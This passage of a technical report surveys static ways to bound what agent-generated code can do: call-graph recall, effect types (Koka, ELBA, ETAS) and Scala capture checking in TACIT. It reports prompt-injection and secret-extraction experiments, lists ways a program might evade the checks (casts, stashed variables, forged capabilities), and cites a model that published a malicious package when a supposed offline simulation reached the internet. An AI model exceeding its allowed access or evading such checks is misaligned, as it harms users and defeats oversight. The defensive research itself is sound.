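UNANALYZED has the largest counts in the table, with 197 direct and 232 indirect entries. A gate with a narrow grant would reject the module for those entries alone, whatever the reason for the network entries. Capslock's approach therefore suits a gate better when the programs are short and the capability map already covers their libraries.

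### How complete real call graphs are

Researchers score call graphs on precision and recall. Precision is the share of calls in the graph that can happen, and recall is the share of possible calls that the graph includes. A sound method has 100% recall by definition, but many practical tools give up full recall for speed and precision, as *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) notes. An extra call in the graph can cause a false alarm at a capability gate, while a missing call can cause the gate to miss a forbidden operation.

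Salis and colleagues compared PyCG's output with call graphs they had drawn by hand for real Python packages. About 99.2% of the calls PyCG reported were real (its precision), but it found only about 69.9% of the real calls (its recall). It was also fast, taking 0.38 seconds per thousand lines of code on average.

PyCG does worse when its call graphs are compared with calls recorded from running programs. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, cite a test on 39 Python projects in which PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the observed calls. Most of the missing calls were on built-in types, such as `text.split()`. These matter little to a capability checker, because splitting text is harmless and the map can list it under "none", so the 49% figure exaggerates the danger. Missing a call to one of the program's own functions is more serious, because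 that function may use any capability.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski examined calls of that sort in two Python programs: asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which finds a website's subdomains. They built call graphs with Joern, a widely used analysis tool, and listed the functions that no path from the program's starting points could reach. When they ran the programs, 113 of the 123 functions listed for asciinema were executed, as were 19 of the 24 listed for Sublist3r. The latest version of Joern also classified the same functions as unreachable.

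These rates are not typical of Python programs, because the researchers chose two programs on which Joern disagreed with a graph drawn by hand. The study is more useful for showing how a few missing calls can hide much of a program. A tool that misses a call also misses every function reachable only through that call, and adding four missing calls to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. So a tool with 95% recall could still miss most of a program's capabilities if the 5% of calls it missed were near the top of the graph.

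The study also casts doubt on the hand-drawn graphs, which come from PyCG's own benchmark. They lacked 34 of the 145 direct calls observed in asciinema and 21 of the 87 in Sublist3r. Some of the calls missing for asciinema were implicit calls that the benchmark may not count, but all of those missing for Sublist3r were ordinary method calls. When a reference graph omits the same difficult calls that the tool misses, the tool's measured recall is too high.

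Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried to repair the results with a rule that changes "unreachable" to "unknown" when a function looks suspicious, such as when its name marks it as private. The rule caught 62 of asciinema's 113 wrong verdicts and 15 of Sublist3r's 19. It caught none of the five cases in which a security scanner had found a possible flaw in code that Joern labelled unreachable, though all five pieces of code ran. They based the rule mostly on the function at the end of a missing path. A gate should instead flag the call that the analyser failed to resolve, because the path breaks there.

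Tools for Java do better on ordinary programs. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a median recall of 0.884 across 31 of them. Android apps are much harder to analyze. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) measured the share of methods run in each app that appeared in the static graph. Even tools that used class hierarchy analysis, the most inclusive of the analyses above, found only 21% to 67%. An analysis can be sound in theory and still miss this much if the tool does not account for all the ways code can start running.

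Newer tools have not clearly solved the problem:

- *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) presents JARVIS, which raised recall to 0.82, from 0.76 for PyCG. When the researchers followed only calls reachable from an application's starting points, the figures were 0.66 and 0.61. When they included the code of libraries as well, precision fell to 0.35 for JARVIS and 0.19 for PyCG.
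- *CPyGraph* (2026) describes an analyser for Python's compiled form. It has 100% recall and 91.40% precision on its developers' own benchmark, but on PyCG's 112 small test programs, it only equals PyCG. Both tools produce a graph with no missing calls for 103 of them.
- *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) uses AI agents to find out why three established Java tools miss calls. The researchers turned on every option for improving soundness and still had 33 real programs on which all three tools missed calls that happened at run time. They had selected programs with missed calls, so this does not give a failure rate.

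A tool can achieve high recall if its designers accept more false calls. *Artemis* (2025) presents a PHP analyser that includes every function an unclear call might refer to. On ten applications, its recall was between 98.3% and 100%, its precision was the lowest of the tools compared, and it took less than a second on each. A gate should also favour recall over precision, although an analyser with 98.3% recall still misses some calls and so does not bound what the program can do.

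A proof of soundness does not guarantee full recall. *NoCFG* (2021) proves that its method is sound for a language simpler than Python. Its recall on five Python projects was 89.01%, because the tool did not support reflection.

Restricting the language would avoid most of the missed calls that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found. In asciinema, 68 of the 73 observed calls that Joern missed involved classes, `with` blocks or generators, none of which exist in Starlark, the restricted form of Python. Some of them don't look like calls. For example, reading `recording.duration` can run a function if the class defines `duration` as a property. In Sublist3r, 15 of the 17 missed calls involved classes. A Starlark program could still put several functions in a dictionary and pick one at run time, so the checker must either count every function in the dictionary as a possible target or reject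 the program.

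## Effect types: making the compiler infer the bound

Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, surveyed the methods compilers then used to track side effects across functions and found that all of them needed the call graph in advance. In a language where functions are ordinary values, an analyser can only approximate that graph. To avoid needing the graph, Lucassen proposed that each function's type record what the function may do when called. The record would stay with the function wherever the program passed or stored it.

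In a language with an effect system, the compiler can infer the bound from the program's types. An ordinary type describes the value that an expression returns, such as a number or a list. An effect type also describes what evaluating the expression may do. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) presented this approach. Lucassen wanted compilers to find code that could safely run in parallel, so his effects were reading, writing and allocating memory. If the effects are instead reading files, writing files and using the network, the same rules compute a capability bound.

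### The rules

Statements in an effect system have this form:

Γ ⊢ *e* : *T* ! *E*

Read aloud, this is "given Γ, expression *e* has type *T* and effects *E*". Γ lists the types of the variables and functions that *e* can use. Function types include effects too: *A* → *B* ! *E* is the type of a function that takes an *A*, returns a *B* and may have the effects *E* when called. Most of the work is done by the rules for defining a function, calling it and widening its effects:

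- Function definition: if Γ, *x* : *A* ⊢ *e* : *B* ! *E*, then the function with parameter *x* and body *e* has type (*A* → *B* ! *E*), and defining it has no effects.
- Application: if Γ ⊢ *f* : (*A* → *B* ! *E*) ! *E*₁ and Γ ⊢ *a* : *A* ! *E*₂, then Γ ⊢ *f*(*a*) : *B* ! (*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ *E*).
- Widening: if Γ ⊢ *e* : *T* ! *E* and *E* ⊆ *E*′, then Γ ⊢ *e* : *T* ! *E*′.

Defining a function doesn't run its body, so the checker records the body's effects in the function's type. Lucassen calls these latent effects. A call adds them to the effects of evaluating the function and its argument. Widening lets the checker assign an expression more effects than it has, which is always safe, but no rule lets it assign fewer.

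An effect system gives a sequence or branch the union of its parts' effects, as the earlier analysis did. It therefore raises the same false alarm on the version of `save` that calls `log` only if a text has negative length. Lucassen considered effects that depend on a branch's condition but did not pursue them.

Here is how the rules apply to `save` in the original invoice program:

| Expression | Type | Effects | Reason |
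|---|---|---|---|
| `len(text)` | Number | none | Type of `len` |
| `post("metrics.example", len(text))` | None | {network} | Application |
| The function `log` | Text → None ! {network} | none | Function definition |
| `str(value)` | Text | none | Type of `str` |
| `write_file("out/summary.txt", text)` | None | {write} | Application |
| `log(text)` | None | {network} | Application |
| The body of `save` | None | {write, network} | Union of its statements |
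| The function `save` | Number → None ! {write, network} | none | Function definition |

Calling `load` has the effect {read} and calling `total` has none, so the last line has the effects {read, write, network}, the same bound that the call graph gave. The user's grant requires the program to have the type `None ! {read, write}`. Widening can only add effects, so no sequence of rules gives the program that type, and the compiler reports a type error.

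Someone still has to state that `post` uses the network, but in the function's type instead of in a capability map. The compiler can infer everything else in the table, so the model doesn't have to write any effect annotations in its program.

The two methods differ once functions become values. Suppose `archive` writes a file and the program chooses between two functions at run time:

```python
actions = {"notify": log, "archive": archive}
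actions[settings["after_save"]](text)
```

All the functions in the dictionary must share a type, so the checker widens the effects of both to {write, network} and assigns those effects to the call. It doesn't have to trace the dictionary's contents, even if another file builds the dictionary, because any function in it must fit the type.

### Functions whose effects depend on their arguments

`map` is a standard function that applies another function to every item in a list. With `read_file` as its argument it reads files, with `len` it has no effects, and with `log` it uses the network. If `map` could have only one fixed set of effects, its type would have to include every effect that any argument might have. Effect polymorphism solves this with a variable:

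`map` : for all *A*, *B* and *E*, (List of *A*, (*A* → *B* ! *E*)) → List of *B* ! *E*

The effects of `map` are those of the function passed to it. The checker fills in *E* separately at each call. Lucassen's thesis used `mapcar`, the same function in Lisp, to illustrate this.

The type also works for the earlier version of `save` that took a function, `after`, to call once it had saved. Its effects are {write} ∪ *E*, where *E* is whatever `after` may do. Passing `log` gives {write, network}, while passing a function with no effects gives {write}.

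A simple call graph has a single entry for `map`. If one part of a program maps `read_file` over a folder and another maps `log` over some messages, the graph shows that `map` may call either, so each part appears to do both. This doesn't affect the bound for the whole program, which does both, but it causes false alarms when the parts have separate limits, for example when one sub-task is allowed only to read. More precise analysers can treat each call to `map` separately, but they take longer.

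The advantage is clearer for libraries. An analyser that examines `map` before any program uses it must rely on assumptions about which functions callers will pass. The polymorphic type is correct for any function they pass, so the compiler can check the library once and then reuse that type.

### Koka and Haskell

Koka, a language from Microsoft Research, makes effects part of every function's type and infers them. In *Koka*, Leijen (2014) gives the example of a function that squares a number. The compiler infers the effect `total`, which means the function has no effects. If the programmer adds a line that prints the number, the compiler infers `io`, for input and output, and the programmer doesn't have to change the function's declaration.

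The main design problem was how to write combinations of effects. A function that calls `f`, then calls `g`, then throws an exception has the effects of `f` and `g` together with `exn`, Koka's name for exceptions. If this combination is written as a union, the compiler may have to solve equations such as *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ = *E*₃ ∪ *E*₄ during inference, and these have no unique solution. An earlier version of Koka recorded which effects must include which others, but the resulting types often became complicated.

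Koka now uses rows, which are lists of effects that may end in a variable. The row `<exn | e>` means exceptions plus any effects `e` stands for. In the example, `f`, `g` and the function that calls them all have this row, and the compiler extends it as needed. Leijen can require the rows to match because it is always safe for a function's type to list effects the function doesn't have.

A row without a variable is closed and permits only the effects it lists, which makes it a natural way to write a grant. Leijen used closed rows for web programs that contain both server code and browser code. The browser code may only change the web page or run forever, so if it calls, even indirectly, a library function that writes to the server's log, the program does not compile.

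Koka's types can also establish properties that a set of capabilities cannot. Leijen proves that an expression without the effect `div` (divergence) always terminates, and that one without `exn` never throws an unhandled exception. To leave `div` out of a recursive function's type, the compiler looks for evidence that each recursive call works on a smaller piece of data. Leijen describes this check as limited and fragile, so many functions that terminate will still have `div` in their types.

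Haskell includes effects in the type of the result. A computation of type `Int` returns a whole number and cannot interact with the outside world, while one of type `IO Int` may interact with it before returning the number. `IO` is a monad, a kind of type that comes with a way to chain steps together. A chain that includes an `IO` step also has an `IO` type, so a programmer cannot put a file operation inside a plain `Int` without bypassing this restriction.

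`IO` is too broad for most grants because it covers everything from printing a line to deleting a disk. Haskell programmers can define narrower types that allow only chosen operations, and researchers have used such types to control agents.

### Agents as typed functions

*Language-Based Agent Control*, by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova at the University of California, San Diego, presents ELBA, a Haskell library. Its `agent` function takes a prompt and a list of functions the model may use. The surrounding code determines the required type of the result. As in LACUNA, the compiler checks the model's program against that type before the program runs, and the model can try again after an error.

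The simplest example is a calculator whose result type is `Int`. A malicious user might ask it to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. If the model writes that program, its type is `IO Int`, and the compiler rejects it. The type `Int` excludes every interaction with the outside world, so nobody has to list file deletion as forbidden.

Leijen points out that a Haskell function from whole numbers to whole numbers may throw an exception or never finish. *Language-Based Agent Control* therefore goes too far in saying that the type also forbids exceptions. Because the function may never finish, a public calculator would also need a time limit.

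A second example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Its result type is `BibIO`, which allows three operations: searching DBLP, fetching an entry and appending an entry to a file. Haskell's general function for writing files has type `IO`, so the agent can't use it in a `BibIO` program. The append function also requires a value of type `Trusted Bib`, which only the fetch function can create, so the agent can sort and filter entries freely but can't save one it made up.

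The researchers tested this on 100 topics, counting a citation as hallucinated if its authors, year or identifier were wrong. None of ELBA's 925 citations were hallucinated, compared with 19 of the 1,002 from an agent that searched the web and wrote the citations itself. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the types, because the second agent did not have the DBLP functions and might have made fewer errors with them.

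Effect types are well suited to agents that create other agents. Suppose the bibliography agent needs to look at a search result before deciding what to do next. Its program can fetch the result and call `agent` again with the result in the new prompt. Since this call is part of a `BibIO` program, Haskell infers that the sub-agent's program must have type `BibIO` too. The parent can set a stricter limit by asking for plain text, which forbids all effects, but it cannot ask for `IO`. The type bounds the sub-agent's program before that program exists, whereas a call graph would have a gap there.

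This also explains why the type system's guarantees provably extend to programs containing agents. The proof replaces each call to `agent` with an ordinary function that obtains the same code, checks it and runs it. The result is an ordinary program, so the language's existing guarantees apply. The proof assumes a limit on how many levels of sub-agents a program can create.

A type such as `BibIO` limits the kind of operation, but most users also care which files a program touches. ELBA therefore has another type, `RIO`, whose file operations require a `Path` value instead of a text filename. A program gets a `Path` for one folder and can derive others from it. The compiler rejects an attempt to read `"/etc/passwd"` directly, because that is text. But only a run-time check stops a program from deriving a `Path` that leads outside the folder.

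### Forcing the injections to work

*Language-Based Agent Control* also tests ELBA on the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The 21 user tasks and 5 attacks make 105 pairs. All four models resisted every attack even without policies, so the ordinary benchmark couldn't show whether the policies helped.

The researchers therefore forced the attacks to work on the sub-agents, which read all outside data in ELBA. A sub-agent normally receives a task along with the data. When the data contained an attack, the researchers left out the task, so the attacker's text became the sub-agent's instructions. They ran the 105 pairs seven times with each model, for 735 attempts per model. With policies on, ELBA resisted every attempt with every model. The table shows the other results.

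| Model | Attacks that succeeded without policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 (42%) | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 (37%) | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 114 (16%) | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 (27%) | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because each involved a visit to a fixed web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 by hand and found no security violations. The policies would have blocked a visit that carried private data in the address.

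The perfect score depends on run-time checks as well as types. ELBA enforces these policies with LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO labels data to record who may see it and which sources influenced it. Each computation also has a current label, which changes as it reads data. If a program fetches a page from an untrusted site and then tries to send the contents somewhere that requires trusted data, LIO stops it with an error.

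The compiler accepts that program because its type shows only that it uses LIO's operations. The types prevent generated code from bypassing LIO, which makes the remaining checks while the program runs. A program can therefore pass the compiler's check, perform some operations and then fail, leaving the half-finished work that checking in advance is supposed to avoid.

Security also reduced the number of completed tasks, by a third with Opus 4.7 and by 44% with Opus 4.8. Most of this loss probably comes from the policies, since without attacks the models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with policies and 14 to 18 without. The main rule is that after an agent reads untrusted data, it has no more privilege than the source of that data. Many ordinary requests, such as reading a web page and then telling a colleague about it, could conflict with this rule. ELBA still completed about twice as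 many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies, though it took about three times as long.

### Requests that never reach the outside world

Koka's function for catching exceptions removes `exn` from the effects of the code it protects, because the exception never reaches the callers. Many effect systems extend this idea to other operations through handlers, which are code that intercepts an operation and supplies a result in its place. For example, a user who wants to preview the invoice program can run it with a handler that intercepts `write_file` and returns without writing anything. The remaining effects would be {read, network}.

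In *ETAS*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy may need to cover the intercepted write as well. Their example is an agent that reviews code and should never try to change it. If someone adds a write inside the reviewer and a handler intercepts it, the effects visible to callers stay the same. But the reviewer is now attempting a write it shouldn't, and that write will happen if someone removes the handler.

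A simulation can also be less isolated than its designers thought. Tan and colleagues cite a security evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5's instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to a public Python repository.

ETAS, a language that Tan and colleagues designed for agents, therefore keeps two records for each piece of code. The first lists the effects that escape because no handler intercepts them. The second summarises, in order, all the operations that the code may request, intercepted or not. In the preview of the invoice program, `write` would appear only in the second record.

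Because the summary has an order, ETAS can check rules such as "request approval before any write". The compiler turns this rule into a small state machine that starts in the state "no approval yet". A request for approval moves it to a state that permits writes, and a write before then moves it to a failure state. The compiler runs every sequence in the summary through the machine, which gives one of three outcomes:

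| Requests the code may make | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Approval, then possibly a write | The compiler proves that the rule holds |
| A write, then approval | The compiler rejects the code |
| Either order, depending on a branch | The compiler accepts the code but keeps a monitor |

The monitor is the same state machine, but it follows the actual requests as the program runs and blocks any that would break the rule. It avoids false alarms when the bad branch never runs, but if that branch does run, the program may stop partway. A gate that must prevent unfinished work would also have to reject the third kind of code.

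The rule only requires the program to request approval, not to get it, so a program that writes after a refusal would still comply. One request also covers any number of later writes. In the example, the program checks the answer before writing. ETAS also relies on the host, the software that carries out the operations, to check that the person consented to this particular change.

Tan and colleagues prove that the two records are sound for a small core of the language. In any run, the host carries out only operations that are among the escaping effects, and the requests so far always match the beginning of some sequence in the summary. So no run breaks an ordering rule, whether the compiler has proved the rule or a monitor enforces it. Where the compiler has proved a rule, the monitor can be removed without changing the program's behavior.

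The proof assumes that every outside operation goes through ETAS and that every tool declares all its effects. It also doesn't describe the compiler exactly. For example, when the reviewer has an intercepted write, the formal method may only keep a monitor, while the compiler rejects the code.

The tests of these checks are very small. Tan and colleagues gave the compiler six short programs. It accepted the two valid programs and rejected four altered versions: one with no approval, one with approval after the write, one with a forbidden write behind a handler, and one with an undeclared write. They also ran part of a coding agent through 10 scripted scenarios, in which handlers intercepted 19 requests. Four scenarios finished normally and six stopped where they should have.

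The language's designers wrote the six programs to exercise particular rules, so the programs are not a random sample. Even if they were, finding no errors in six programs would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 40%. The tests show that the basic features work, but they are not enough to estimate a rate of misses or false alarms, and none of them involved an attacker trying to get past the compiler.

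A larger test compared the state machines with a direct reading of 384 rules, on every sequence of up to six requests using three kinds of operation. The two agreed in all 419,712 comparisons, which is good evidence that the translation from rules to state machines is correct. However, Tan and colleagues ran the test on a separate model written in Python, so it provides little evidence about the compiler.

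### The cost of annotations and rejections

Effect systems have existed since the 1980s, but few programmers use them. In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller found only one example in a widely used industrial language, Java's checked exceptions, which make a method declare the errors it may throw. They blame verbosity for the low adoption, especially in functions like `map` whose effects depend on their arguments. *Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* (2026) notes that much of the research after the early systems used effects only inside the compiler, where programmers never saw them.

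The burden is greatest in large programs that people maintain for years. If someone adds a network call to `log`, the declared effects of `save` become wrong, and so do those of every function that calls `save`. A generated script avoids most of this because the compiler can infer the effects of its functions and nobody has to update the script later. People still have to write types for the tools and the grant, but a call-graph checker would also require them to write a capability map and a grant.

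A bigger obstacle is that Python and JavaScript, the languages agents mostly write, have no effect system, so the model has to use a less familiar language or a new one. ELBA's results suggest that strong models can manage this in Haskell. On AgentDojo, they needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and retries took 3.4% of the running time. Only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model never produced a program that passed the type checker. LACUNA's compiler rejected far more programs, but the models, tasks and language were different, so the figures are not directly comparable.

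The evidence for ETAS is indirect. Tan and colleagues had an agent revise its own ETAS code over five rounds, with the compiler checking each revision against fixed limits. The agent's accuracy on 256 financial questions rose from 69.9% to 78.9%, so the checks left room for useful changes.

In ELBA, then, rejected programs cause much less trouble than strict policies. The type checker reports errors before anything has run, and the model can usually fix them. When a policy forbids something the task requires, another attempt won't help, and someone has to decide whether to change the policy.

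## Capability types: tracking which resource a value can use

The effect `write` covers every folder that a program could write to. A user who grants access only to `out/` needs a narrower bound, which ELBA could get only by checking paths at run time. With capability types, the program must instead hold an object for each resource it uses, and the compiler records in each value's type which of those objects the value can use. A function that saves a file in `out/` then has the bound {`out`}, which covers only that folder.

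### Acting only through references

In the object-capability model, code can act on a resource only through a reference that other code gave it. A reference is an ordinary value that programs can store and pass on, but they cannot make one up the way they can make up a file name. Zhao and colleagues trace the model to Dennis and Van Horn (1966) and Miller (2006). Joe-E applied it to Java. Odersky and colleagues list other uses, including operating systems such as Hydra and Fuchsia, and the CHERI processor design.

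Here is the invoice program rewritten in Scala this way. The host supplies the objects `invoices`, which can only read its folder, and `out`, which can only write to its own folder. The caret after a type marks the value as an object capability for the compiler to track.

```scala
def load(folder: InFolder^): List[Double] =
  folder.readAll().map(text => text.toDouble)

def total(amounts: List[Double]): Double =
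  amounts.sum

def log(net: Network^, text: String): Unit =
  net.post("metrics.example", text.length)

def save(folder: OutFolder^, value: Double): Unit =
  val text = value.toString
  folder.write("summary.txt", text)
  log(net, text)                       // error: Not found: net

save(out, total(load(invoices)))
```

The definition of `log` compiles, because a function may ask for any object it likes. Compilation fails where `save` calls `log`, since there is no `net` to pass. The compiler treats this like a misspelt name, and it needs neither a call graph nor a map entry for `post`. When the model tries to repair the program, it has several options:

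| What the model tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adds a `net` parameter to `save` | The error moves to the last line, which has no network object to pass |
| Creates a new `Network` object | The compiler refuses, provided that the host made the constructor private |
| Casts `out` to the type `Network` | The compiler refuses if it forbids unchecked casts |
| Calls Java's own network library | The compiler refuses if it restricts which libraries the program can use |
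| Deletes the call to `log` | The program compiles |

### What capture sets add

Controlling which names are available is enough for this program, because no part of it may use the network. Suppose instead that the invoices are in several currencies, and the user lets the program fetch exchange rates from `rates.example`. The host now has to supply `net`, and the code that reads the invoices could use it too. This is hard to see when the code is a function value, because the function keeps access to any outside variables its body mentions, and an ordinary type such as "function from text to number" doesn't show which ones.

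Scala 3's capture checking records in a value's type which capabilities the value may hold. Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* explains that `T^{a, b}` is the type of values with the ordinary type `T` that may hold the object capabilities `a` and `b`. The part in braces is the capture set, which the compiler can usually infer. If `f` is a file, the function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, so anyone who receives the function can tell from its type that it may use `f`. A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Unit`. The double arrow in `String => Unit` allows any captures.

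The host can now require a pure function for reading each invoice:

```scala
def load(folder: InFolder^, parse: String -> Double): List[Double] =
  folder.readAll().map(parse)

load(invoices, text => {
  net.post("rates.example", text)
  text.toDouble
})
```

The function in the last four lines has the type `String ->{net} Double`, but `load` requires `String -> Double`, so the compiler rejects the program. Checking the server's name would not have caught this, because the grant allows `rates.example`.

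The program could try to get around the rule with a variable:

```scala
var stash = ""
load(invoices, text => { stash = text; text.toDouble })
net.post("rates.example", stash)
```

This function sends nothing itself, but it stores an invoice in `stash`, where a later line can send it. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* therefore counts mutable variables as capabilities. The function's capture set is {`stash`}, so it is not pure and the compiler rejects it.

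As with effects, a value with a smaller capture set can be used wherever a larger one is allowed. The compiler also tracks which objects were made from others. In Scala's example, a program uses a file system object, `fs`, to create a logger. Code that captures only the logger can add log entries but cannot perform other file operations. That code can be used wherever {`fs`} is allowed, because the logger's file access comes entirely from `fs`.

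Capture sets can also make access temporary. Suppose `usingLogFile` opens a log file, passes it to a block of code and closes it when the block ends:

```scala
val later = usingLogFile { file => () => file.write(0) }
later()
```

The block returns a function that will write to the file after it has closed. Without capture checking, the program compiles and then crashes on the second line. Capture checking makes the compiler reject the first line, because the returned function has the type `() ->{file} Unit`, so the type of `later` would have to mention `file`, which does not exist outside the block. The same rule stops the block from saving the function in an outside variable. The block can still return an ordinary list of numbers that it computed while the file was open, but not a lazy list that would write to the file later, as the program reads each number.

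Older object-capability languages forbid global references, because any code could use them. The main program then has to pass every object through each function on the way to the code that needs it. Scala can allow a global console, because the console appears in the capture set of any function that uses it. Scala can also pass objects implicitly, so programmers don't have to write them at every call.

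### Safe mode

Capture sets mean little if a program can remove them. For example, a cast could turn the type `String ->{net} Double` into `String -> Double`. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted form of the language that closes such routes, which Mazur, in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, presented as an experimental feature for untrusted code, including code from agents. It has six rules:

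1. The program cannot use unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
2. It cannot use the module `caps.unsafe`, which contains ways around capture checking.
3. It cannot use annotations that switch off checks.
4. It cannot use reflection at run time.
5. The compiler must track captures, including changes to variables.
6. The program can use global objects only if their own code is safe.

The sixth rule blocks Java's network library in the invoice program. The compiler has a list of standard library code that it assumes is safe. The list includes most of Scala's own package and a few Java classes, such as the one for text. Even `println` is not on the list, because its type does not show the effect of printing.

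Developers can let safe programs call a library by marking it `@assumeSafe`. Scala's example is a mail function that shows the user each message and sends it only if the user agrees. An agent's program can call this function but not the underlying mailer. The compiler does not verify that the marked library is safe, so the mark works much like "Trustworthy" in Haskell.

The sixth rule also does not apply to objects the host passes in, so whoever designs them has to review each method, as Joe-E's designers did for Java's library.

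Safe mode allows exceptions, because so many ordinary operations can fail that tracking them all would be impractical. A pure function could therefore throw an exception that contains an invoice. The host has to catch exceptions from untrusted code and turn them into ordinary values, which it can then keep secret. The compiler prevents exceptions from carrying object capabilities.

Machine-checked proofs show that the type system behind capture checking is sound, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own proof.

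### TACIT

In March 2026, Odersky and colleagues presented TACIT, a server that compiles an agent's Scala code and runs it only if it passes. An agent doesn't need to be written in Scala to use it. The design requires three properties, in which "capability" means an object capability:

- **Capability safety:** a program cannot forge a capability or hide the fact that it needs one.
- **Capability completeness:** every operation that matters for safety needs a capability, except for those that the runtime can contain, such as exceptions.
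- **Local purity:** the type system can require a piece of code to use only certain capabilities, or none.

The invoice program shows why all three are necessary. Without the first, it could make its own `Network` object. Without the second, it could use Java's network library without a `Network` object. Without the third, the function that reads invoices could use the connection meant for exchange rates.

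TACIT uses local purity to protect secrets. Suppose a user wants an agent to compare confidential contracts, but the agent's model runs on another company's servers and must not see them. When the agent's program reads a contract, it gets a `Classified[String]`, a wrapper around the text. To work on the text, the program passes a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result. The program can count the words in a contract, for example, but the count is also classified. If the program prints the count, the agent sees `Classified(****)` while the user sees the number on a separate channel.

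Summarising a contract requires a language model, so TACIT provides a function called `chat`, which sends classified text to a second, trusted model and wraps the reply. `chat` needs no object capability, even though it sends data to another service. The compiler's checks protect the text only if the administrator has chosen a model that keeps it private. If the administrator entered the address of an untrusted provider by mistake, the same programs would still compile and the contracts would leak.

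TACIT's library is less strict about ordinary data. A program can request network access by calling `requestNetwork` with a list of servers, and the library then blocks connections to any others. But the program writes that list itself, and TACIT gives every program the object it needs to make the call. The invoice program could therefore request access to `metrics.example`, still compile, and send its data there. According to the later documentation in Glama's *TACIT*, a copy in a directory of agent tools, administrators can optionally set an outer limit on servers, which the library checks at run time. The compiler can enforce the user's grant only if the host withholds the network object, as in the rewritten program.

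It is also unclear how much of safe mode TACIT used at first. Odersky and colleagues describe compiling all agent code in safe mode, but in March 2026 the project's own page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, described a validator that searched programs for forbidden patterns and listed a move to the compiler's safe mode as planned. A list of forbidden patterns has the same weakness as ADsafe's list. The later documentation lists the compiler's safe mode as on by default.

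### How well TACIT kept secrets

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, some of which contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 tasks, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or while posing as someone with authority. They ran all 131 trials on each model, with and without the wrapper. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

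| Model | Wrapper | Secure, injections (120) | Secure, malicious users (11) | Secure, all (131) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% | 88.3% |

No secret leaked with the wrapper. Without it, the injections succeeded only 3 times in 240, so the test shows little about whether types stop injections. The trials with malicious users are more informative, because those users obtained secrets in 10 of 22 trials without the wrapper.

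The compiler stopped some real attacks. In one, the agent's program tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`, and the compiler reported that the function captured the capability for printing where `map` required an empty capture set. Odersky and colleagues credit the type system with blocking every attack, which slightly overstates its role, because a trial also counted as secure if the model refused or if the program printed a wrapped secret, which came out as asterisks.

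Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. Its higher completion rate with the wrapper therefore probably doesn't mean that types made it more capable.

TACIT's small lead over ordinary tool calls came from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with ten runs per task:

| Model | Airline tasks solved, tool calls / TACIT | Retail tasks solved, tool calls / TACIT | Programs that needed a retry, airline / retail |
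|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% / 45.2% | 53.3% / 57.0% | 1.58% / 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% / 61.0% | 75.1% / 77.5% | 1.43% / 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% / 58.6% | 74.6% / 75.5% | 7.93% / 1.57% |

Programs that failed to compile needed an average of 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Common mistakes included forgetting that a value might be missing and writing prices with a single dollar sign, which has a special meaning in Scala text. The tools' published signatures contain no capture sets, so these scores probably measure how well models write typed Scala more than how well they work with a narrow set of granted capabilities.

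TACIT did slightly worse on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. MiniMax M2.5, the only model tested, resolved 41.7% of them with TACIT and 43.3% with a coding agent's usual tools, a difference of five issues. Odersky and colleagues suggest that this kind of work relies on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

### The injection that got through

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with two models and 1,926 attack trials. AgentDojo counted one attack as successful. A user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but the attack counted as a success because the agent quoted the reviews, including the second hotel's name, in its answer.

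The type system did not fail, because the policy allowed hotel reviews to reach the user. But an attacker can still use an agent to show a person misleading text. No capture set would reveal this, because showing text to the user is part of the agent's job.

Most of the AgentDojo tools that return outside text, such as emails and web pages, wrap it in `Classified`, so the agent's model never receives instructions injected into that text. This could explain much of the result. It is less clear how much purity contributed. Odersky and colleagues warned the models that any side effects inside a function passed to `map` would happen immediately. Because pure functions have no side effects, the warning may mean that some of the tools did not require an object capability.

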